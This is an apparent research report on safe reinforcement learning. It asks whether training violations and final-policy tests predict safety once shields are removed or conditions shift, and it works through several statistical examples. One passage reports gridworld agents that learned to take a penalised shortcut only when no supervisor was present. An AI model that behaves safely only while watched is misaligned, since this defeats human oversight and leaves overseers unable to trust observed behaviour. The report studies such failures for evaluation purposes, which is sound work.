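A working penalty does not always prevent forgetting. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents on Atari games in which certain events counted as catastrophes. Their baseline agent, whose only protection was a penalty for each catastrophe, failed to stop causing them. The researchers attributed this to forgetting. Moeini and colleagues cite the risk of forgetting as one reason to keep an agent's parameters fixed at test time.

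If cost falls, stays low and then jumps during training, that can be a warning of this kind of forgetting. In a Lagrangian run, a fine that has dropped too far can also produce this pattern, so the experimenter should also check the fine. A jump in cost while the fine is high and steady suggests forgetting. The cost rate averages the jump with the rest of training, and cumulative overshoot misses it unless cost exceeds the limit. A final-policy test measures the agent's starting cost but not how fast the agent will change. Measuring that requires continuing to train on reward alone and testing the policy's true cost at intervals.

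### Training behind a safety filter

Some designers use a filter instead of a cost signal during training. The agent then learns from reward alone, while the filter keeps its unsafe actions from taking effect. If someone later removes the filter, the agent loses the only thing that kept it out of hazards.

A common filter replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$, the robot carries out

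$$\Phi(s,a)=\arg\min_{\tilde a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\|\tilde a-a\|^2 .$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) uses the term "action aliasing" for a side effect of this rule, in which many different unsafe proposals become the same safe action. Suppose the highest safe speed near a hazard is 0.5 metres per second. The filter turns proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 metres per second into 0.5. All three lead to the same next state and the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the mildest. Without the filter, the robot moves at the speed the agent proposes. If it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 9 centimetres to stop from 0.6 metres per second and 1 metre to stop from 2.

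The effect reaches the policy through its critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow each action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that a perfect critic gives all the aliased actions the same value, so it provides no gradient in the direction that leads back to the safe set. They illustrate this with one state from a simulated quadrotor balancing task. After 50 updates with the filter, the policy had never proposed an action in the safe set. Without the filter, 50 updates led the policy to the best action, which was safe, but an agent that learns this way may carry out unsafe actions first. An inaccurate critic can accidentally help, because its errors may give the aliased actions different values.

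Filters that block actions outright have a similar problem. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that gives the agent a mask of allowed actions at every step. If the network's score for action $a$ is $\ell_a$, the probability of an allowed action under such a mask satisfies

$$\log\pi(a)=\ell_a-\log\sum_{b\ \text{allowed}}e^{\ell_b}.$$

A blocked action's score does not appear in the masked policy's action probabilities, so an update from a state where the action is blocked does nothing to lower that score. Suppose that in one such state the unmasked network would choose an unsafe action 40% of the time and two safe ones 50% and 10%. With the mask, the agent chooses the safe actions 83% and 17% of the time and never violates the constraint. Once the mask is removed, it takes the unsafe action in 40% of its visits to that state.

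The mask works very well when measured by violations during training. In a grid where the agent could slip into lava, masked agents had few violations and earned high reward early, while an unmasked agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the constraint throughout training. In a second grid, the danger was an adversary. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes the shield as helpful there because the agent could concentrate on the task instead of learning to avoid being caught, but this benefit lasts only while the shield stays on.

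A designer can give the agent a reason to avoid actions the filter would correct by subtracting a penalty of $w\|a-\Phi(s,a)\|^2$ from the reward. With $w=1$, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 metres per second incur penalties of 0.01, 0.25 and 2.25. In principle, the best policy never needs the filter under any positive weight, because the agent could always propose the corrected action itself and get the same next state and reward without the penalty.

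Markgraf and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2, and on a pendulum task the larger ones could make performance much worse. They also examined a version that adds the distance to the policy's training loss instead of the reward. This moves proposals only to the edge of the safe set, which leaves no margin if the filter is removed. Their alternative, a separate critic that predicts future penalties, could move proposals into the interior.

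### Switching the filter off

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents without the shield used in their training. The shield estimates the probability that each available route will lead to a violation, such as a collision with another agent, within a fixed number of moves. With its threshold $\delta$ set to 0.5, it blocks any route that is more than twice as risky as the safest one.

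Agents trained with a shield were worse at avoiding violations once it was removed than an agent trained without one, even when they had lost 100 points for every blocked action during training. The penalty should have removed the incentive to propose blocked actions, so aliasing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that the shield kept the agents out of dangerous positions, so they may have learned not to propose bad moves without learning how to recover from them.

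Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their shield tracks every state that an agent with incomplete observations might be in, and allows only actions that leave a safe way to the goal from all of them. They switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually, and their summary claims that agents remain safe afterwards. Their detailed results are weaker. Some violations still occurred when the shield was switched off gradually, and Carr and colleagues acknowledge that even a trained agent sometimes behaves unsafely without a shield.

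The two studies may differ because a gradual switch-off lets the agent learn while it still has some protection. The agent sometimes carries out an unsafe action, sees the result and adjusts, so it still learns avoidance by committing violations, but it commits fewer of them. Carr and colleagues suggest switching off a shield when it is stricter than necessary, for example where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not dangerous. An agent that must never enter such a state should keep its shield.

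Saunders and colleagues had a human watch the agent play for about four hours and block any action that would have caused a catastrophe. A classifier trained on these decisions then took over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this method prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. When they were more complex, the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged, and some catastrophes occurred. The agent had clearly not stopped proposing the actions that the classifier was meant to block. The baseline with penalties and no blocker suggests that removing the blocker and relying on penalties would not have been safe either.

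A policy that gets a perfect safety score without its filter may still be unsafe under conditions that the test did not cover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) compared a learned policy with a shielded one at balancing a pole on a cart. Without a shield, the learned policy was safe in every run. When the experiment lasted longer, its probability of staying safe fell to almost zero, while the shielded policy remained safe in every run.

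Because a working filter keeps unsafe proposals out of every cost score, neither the training record nor a final-policy test with the filter on can predict the effect of removal. The number of interventions is more useful. A filter that changes only unsafe proposals has no effect on an episode in which it never steps in, and the robot would have behaved identically without it. If the filter intervenes in a share $q$ of test episodes, then

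$$J_C^{\text{no filter}}(\pi)\le J_C^{\text{filter}}(\pi)+qT.$$

The bound is small only when the test includes many episodes and few interventions. Even 128 episodes without an intervention still allow a true intervention rate of about 2.3%, and with 1,000-step episodes this could mean an expected cost of 23 once the filter is removed. If the filter intervenes in most episodes, the bound is useless, and the experimenter has to run the policy without the filter in a simulator.

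### When the agent can observe that penalties are off

A frozen policy can also change its behaviour if it can observe whether penalties apply. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent can reach its goal faster by crossing a certain tile. It loses 30 points for crossing only when a supervisor is present, and it can observe whether one is. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way, so they keep a separate score, hidden from the agent, that always subtracts the 30 points. Both standard algorithms they tested learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was absent.

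A safety metric can miss violations that occur only without supervision, depending on who counts them and how the counts are averaged. Suppose a robot spends 40 steps per episode in hazards when its supervisor is absent and none when the supervisor is present, and that half of all episodes are supervised. If the cost log runs only under supervision, both the training record and the final-policy test show a cost of zero. An independent count gives an average of 20, which is still within a limit of 25. Only separate averages for supervised and unsupervised episodes show that the robot will exceed the limit when unsupervised.

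## Calculating whether either metric predicts safety after a shift

A metric could predict the level of cost after a shift. For example, a designer could use a policy's average of 20 hazard steps per episode in training conditions to estimate its average on a slippery floor. Or the metric could predict only the order, so that the safer of two policies before the shift is also safer afterwards, even if both costs rise. A designer needs the level to decide whether to deploy a policy at all, but only the order to choose between several.

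Metrics can be used to rank algorithms, seeds or checkpoints, and a metric that works for one may fail for another. A comparison of algorithms doesn't help an engineer who has settled on PPO-Lag and trained ten seeds choose which seed to deploy. Training-time metrics are awkward for comparing checkpoints from a single run, because a count of violations can only go up and so ranks them by age. If the policy becomes safer as it learns, the latest checkpoint is the safest but has the most past violations.

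### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. Rank $n$ policies from safest to least safe on one score, then again on the other, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$. If there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Tied policies share the average of their ranks, and $\rho$ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Since $\rho$ depends only on the ranks, adding 10 to every cost after the shift doesn't change it.

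The data for this calculation come from the diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues, who trained policies on one virtual patient and tested them on nine others. The study reports no rank correlations. The ranks below and all correlations in this section were calculated for this report from published averages.

| Algorithm | Time in range: training, unseen | $d^2$ | Risk index: training, unseen | $d^2$ |
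|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 2, 3 | 1 | 2, 5 | 9 |
| CPO | 3, 2 | 1 | 4, 1 | 9 |
| PPO-Lag | 4, 4 | 0 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| CRPO | 5, 5 | 0 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| RCPO | 6, 7 | 1 | 6, 6 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lag | 7, 6 | 1 | 7, 7 | 0 |
| PCPO | 8, 8 | 0 | 8, 8 | 0 |
| Sum | | 4 | | 24 |

For time in range, $\rho=1-24/504=0.95$. For the risk index it is $1-144/504=0.71$, and FOCOPS and CPO account for most of the disagreement.

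Including PCPO, which never learned to control glucose, inflates both correlations. It ranks last on every list, so it adds nothing to the sum of squared differences, but it raises $n$ from 7 to 8 and the denominator from 336 to 504. Without PCPO, the correlations are 0.93 and 0.57.

If the order on unseen patients were random, all 40,320 possible orders of eight algorithms would be equally likely. Fewer than 5% of them give a correlation of at least 0.74 in either direction, so 0.74 is roughly the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. The correlation for time in range is easily significant, and the correlation for the risk index falls just short. With seven algorithms, the threshold rises to about 0.79, and the correlation for time in range is still significant.

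This calculation treats each average as exact, although each comes from only three seeds. On unseen patients, the algorithms in third to seventh place for time in range are within 1.4 points of one another, and four of those five have a reported spread of more than 2 points. If a new set of seeds reversed the order of those five, the correlation would fall from 0.95 to 0.43. Testing the same policies before and after the shift also lets a lucky seed raise both scores. In such cases, the first score predicts the second for those policies, but not for new policies trained with the same algorithm.

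The algorithms' ranking was much more stable than their time in range. Excluding PCPO, average time in range fell from 85.8% on the training patients to 75.4% on the unseen ones. The gap between the best and worst algorithms also shrank by about half, from 6.6 points to 3.6.

For each of the seven algorithms, subtracting the average drop of the other six from its score on the training patients predicts its score on unseen patients to within 2.7 points. But calculating that average requires test results from unseen patients, which a designer who has only the training patients doesn't have.

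### Equal scores that separate under stress

In the main diabetes experiments, simulated patients follow every recommendation that passes the simulator's safety checks. In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues also tested patients who follow only 75% or 50% of these recommendations, which changes the dynamics further. The appendix gives each algorithm's time in range with the forecasting shield and the shield's contribution. Subtracting the contribution gives the time in range without the shield. The table shows how well the algorithms' ranking under full compliance matches their ranking under reduced compliance.

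| | 75% compliance | 50% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Without shield | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| With shield | 0.83 | 0.19 |

With the shield, CRPO was the best algorithm under full compliance, at 86.2% of time in range. At 50% compliance it fell to seventh, at 76.5%, while CPO lost less than 3 points and moved from fourth to first. PPO-Lag and RCPO were at 84.4% and 84.3% under full compliance, but 3.5 points apart at 50%. Excluding PCPO changes the correlation from 0.19 to −0.21.

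These figures are noisy. Without the shield, the larger change preserved the order perfectly and the smaller one did not, which is more likely chance than a real effect. RCPO's shielded score under full compliance had a spread of 11 points across seeds. Kwon and colleagues also picked the shield strength with the best average for each algorithm and compliance level, which favours lucky results.

Similar gaps between safety in training and safety in deployment have appeared in safe reinforcement learning since at least 2019, when Kenton and colleagues tested agents with perfect training scores in new lava grids. Zubia and colleagues' guides later showed the same kind of gap under new mass and friction.

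Constrained training makes such ties common, because final costs tend to cluster at the limit. If every policy has the same final cost, all the ranks are tied and $\rho$ is undefined. If the costs differ by a few tenths, as on CRAX's Point Goal task, their order could be mostly sampling error. Tomilin and colleagues point out that two algorithms can end with the same reward and cost after very different amounts of violation during training. A training-time metric can therefore add the most information when final costs are tied.

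### Training violations beside shifted tests

The diabetes correlations test only a final-policy metric, because Kwon and colleagues published no training costs for individual runs.

Other studies report both metrics but don't test the algorithms after a shift. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments of Eckel and colleagues, the rank correlation between cost rate and final cost was 1.0 on Point Circle, 0.9 on Hopper Velocity and 0.15 on Point Goal. With five algorithms, only a correlation of 1.0 is significant at the 5% level.

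It is tempting to join the two kinds of result: if training violations predict final cost, and final cost predicts cost after a shift, then training violations should predict cost after a shift. But correlations do not chain like this. Write $T$ for the training-time metric, $F$ for final cost and $S$ for cost after the shift. If all three come from the same runs, the first two correlations only restrict the third to the range

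$$\rho_{TF}\,\rho_{FS}\ \pm\ \sqrt{(1-\rho_{TF}^2)(1-\rho_{FS}^2)}.$$

If both known correlations are 0.7, this is $0.49\pm0.51$, so the third could be anything from $-0.02$ to 1. When the two correlations come from different tasks, as here, even this range doesn't apply.

Driving research counts violations during training and also tests agents in unseen layouts. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) uses MetaDrive, a simulator that generates its own roads, with 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. It reports each method's total violations during training and its violations in the test scenes. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) counts crashes during training and then tests the agent in a separate set of environments. Its comparison includes CPO, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag.

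A correlation across the methods in these papers would be hard to interpret. In the 2022 experiments, a human expert overrode the learning agent on about 8,300 of 30,000 training steps, but the agent drove alone in the tests. The tests therefore changed the roads and removed the human safety filter at the same time. The methods also use different amounts of training data, and longer training tends to raise total violations regardless of the policy's quality. No study seems to report both metrics and the cost after the shift for the same runs when the shift changes the dynamics or removes the cost signal.

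The test roads also have to be new, which is easy to get wrong. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) compared PPO-Lag in MetaDrive with a version that adds signals from a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text. MetaDrive chooses a scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder. With the default of 100 scenarios, test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 selected training scenarios 0 to 19, and both methods had a catastrophe rate of about 40%. With 10,000 scenarios, a gap between the methods appeared.

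However, the correction doesn't work under the same rule, because dividing 10,000 by 10,000 leaves a remainder of 0 and the test seeds would still select scenarios 0 to 19. The gap is not evidence about unseen roads unless the training runs excluded those scenarios in some other way. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which tests the same two methods, places its MetaDrive test scenarios within the training pool and treats the results as in-distribution. The overlap is unknown because nobody recorded which scenarios each run sampled.

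### What else could produce a correlation

A correlation between either metric and cost after a shift could have causes that have little to do with learning to avoid hazards.

Inactive policies can inflate the correlation. A robot that barely moves has a low cost in training, in the final test and on almost any floor. Suppose three inactive policies have final costs of 0, 1 and 2, and costs of 1, 0 and 2 after a shift. Three active policies have final costs of 20, 22 and 24, and costs of 90, 60 and 30 after the shift. The rank correlation is 0.71 across all six policies but −1 among the three that do the task. The metric separates the robots that move from those that don't, but it ranks the active ones in reverse order of their cost after the shift.

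Such policies are common enough to matter. Eckel and colleagues describe WCSAC's policies in their small circle environment as safe but very conservative. FOCOPS also learns such a policy on CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task.

Reward can affect the correlation even among active policies. A robot that reaches 30 goals per episode passes more hazards than one that reaches 10, so it has more chances to slide into one when friction falls. Its higher cost after the shift may come from reaching more goals rather than from driving less carefully. Measuring cost per goal or comparing only policies with similar rewards would help separate these two explanations.

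The effect of tuning is harder to remove, because good settings can improve an algorithm's scores both before and after a shift. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip range, which limits how far a single update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. On Point Push, this raised the rewards of PPO-Lag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. A correlation across algorithms may therefore partly measure how well the experimenters tuned each one. Kwon and colleagues tuned only the learning rates, choosing from two values for the policy and three for the critic. They call PCPO's result a training failure, and different settings might have fixed it.

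### A study that would separate the causes

A better test would compare many runs of one algorithm on one task, with all settings fixed in advance. This removes differences in tuning between algorithms and lets the experimenter vary training violations deliberately. Half of the runs, chosen at random, could start with a cost limit of 10 per episode and the other half with a limit of 100. Every run would spend the second half of training under the real limit of 25. If episodes lasted 1,000 steps and costs followed the limits exactly, both groups would finish at a cost of 25 per episode, but the first would have a cost rate of 0.0175 and no overshoot, while the second would have a cost rate of 0.0625 and an overshoot of 1.5.

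In practice, the final costs would not match exactly, and the experimenter would need enough test episodes to measure them precisely. If episodic costs have a standard deviation of 30, then 10,000 episodes give a standard error of 0.3. Keeping only the runs that finish close to 25 with similar rewards could make the two groups less comparable than random assignment had made them, because the starting limit may affect which runs are kept. Analysing all the runs as well would show whether this selection changes the answer.

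Copies of each frozen policy would then go through the three changes separately:

- **Unseen layouts.** The policy drives in layouts from a different generator. The experimenter saves the layouts themselves as well as the seeds, since *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* found that Bullet Safety-Gym doesn't reproduce the same starting observation from the same seed.
- **Changed dynamics.** The layouts stay as they were in training, and the robot's mass or friction changes.
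- **No cost signal.** The copy resumes learning on reward alone, and the experimenter measures its true cost at intervals.

Each change needs to be tested at several strengths. If a change is so mild that every policy stays safe, or so severe that every policy fails, the policies can hardly be ranked by safety.

To find out whether the training record adds anything to the final test, the experimenter can calculate a partial correlation:

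$$\rho_{TS\cdot F}=\frac{\rho_{TS}-\rho_{TF}\,\rho_{FS}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TF}^2)(1-\rho_{FS}^2)}}.$$

The partial correlation estimates how strongly training violations and cost after the shift are related among policies with the same final cost. Suppose training violations have a correlation of 0.5 with cost after the shift and 0.6 with final cost, and final cost has a correlation of 0.8 with cost after the shift. The partial correlation is $(0.5-0.48)/0.48\approx0.04$, so final cost accounts for almost all of the 0.5 correlation. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a short project summary, holds that training and testing metrics each reveal details that the other misses. A partial correlation clearly different from zero would support that claim for safety after a shift.

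By a standard approximation, an experimenter needs about 30 training runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% level, and about 90 runs for a correlation of 0.3. Extra test episodes cannot replace these runs. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole training runs instead of single episodes, as *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* does for its catastrophe rates. In CRAX, 90 runs are feasible. One 500-million-step run of PPO on the reaching task takes 13 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 90 would take about 20 hours, plus testing time.

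If the runs with more early violations also had higher costs after the shift, despite equal final costs, a designer would have a reason to reject policies with bad training records. If those runs had lower costs after the shift, the policies may have learned something about hazards from their early violations that the final test didn't measure. A correlation close to zero with a narrow confidence interval would mean that, for this algorithm and task, the training record adds little to the final test as a predictor of safety after the shift.
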